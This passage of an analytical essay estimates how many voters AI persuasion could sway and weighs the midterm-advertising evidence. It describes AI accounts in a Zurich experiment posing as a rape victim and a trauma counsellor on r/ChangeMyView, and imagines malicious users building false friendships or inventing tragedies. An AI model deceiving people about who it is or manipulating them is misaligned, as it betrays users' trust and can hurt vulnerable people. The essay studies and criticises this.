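| Voters who stay for a long conversation | 10–20% of those who reply | 1,700–3,400 |
| Voters who change their answer | 21 points, from the open conversation about UBI | 360–710 |
| Voters whose answer is still changed months later | 14%, from the follow-up to the human–AI contest | 50–100 |

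The result depends most on the assumption that short exchanges have no effect. If the AI were equally persuasive with all 17,000 people who replied, about 3,600 would change their answer and 500 would still hold the new view months later. Under either assumption, most people drop out before any argument begins. Doubling either the model's persuasiveness or the number of people who reply would double the final number.

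The owner of a popular assistant is in the opposite position, with weak persuasion but a large audience. If the 1 percentage point effect in the UBI experiment held across a million users, 10,000 of them would change their answer, many more than in the texting example. That estimate already accounts for users who never heard the argument. It is also very uncertain. The interval runs from 16,000 people moving away from the argued position to 37,000 moving toward it, and the issue was unusually easy. Still, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge, an effect that looks negligible in an experiment could decide a close election if the assistant had enough users.

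### The dispute over present effects

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside the laboratory, its effects should have been visible in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the advertisements had caused a late swing towards the Republicans, polls would have underestimated them. Instead, polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

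This argument is evidence against very large effects, but not against moderate ones. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and polls miss by several points for many other reasons. An AI-generated advertisement is also just a cheaply produced static message, so its failure is weak evidence about the effects of conversations. Tadepalli's explanation for the missing effects is more convincing. Participants in experiments have agreed to pay attention to long, dense conversations, while people elsewhere can close the window. The UBI experiment, which came out a week later, supports this view.

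Linch shares Tadepalli's doubts about present effects, but thinks the experiments may understate what models can do. Researchers face practical and ethical limits that a malicious user would ignore. For example, they can't spend months building a false friendship with a participant or invent a personal tragedy to win sympathy. Published studies also lag behind the newest models.

The best-known evidence for hidden ability comes from a 2025 experiment by University of Zurich researchers on r/ChangeMyView. Their AI accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds, and some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had not agreed to take part and did not know they were talking to an AI. This was a serious breach of research ethics, because the deception can hurt people who discuss abuse with someone they believe is a victim or a counsellor. The researchers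 scrapped the study after a backlash and did not publish it, so the 98th-percentile figure is much weaker evidence than the results of the large preregistered experiments.

Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. That is a fair point about capability, but people post on ChangeMyView because they want others to argue with them, so the AI accounts didn't have to win their attention. The experiment therefore suggests that models can be persuasive to a willing audience outside a paid survey, but it doesn't show how they would get the attention of people who haven't asked for an argument.
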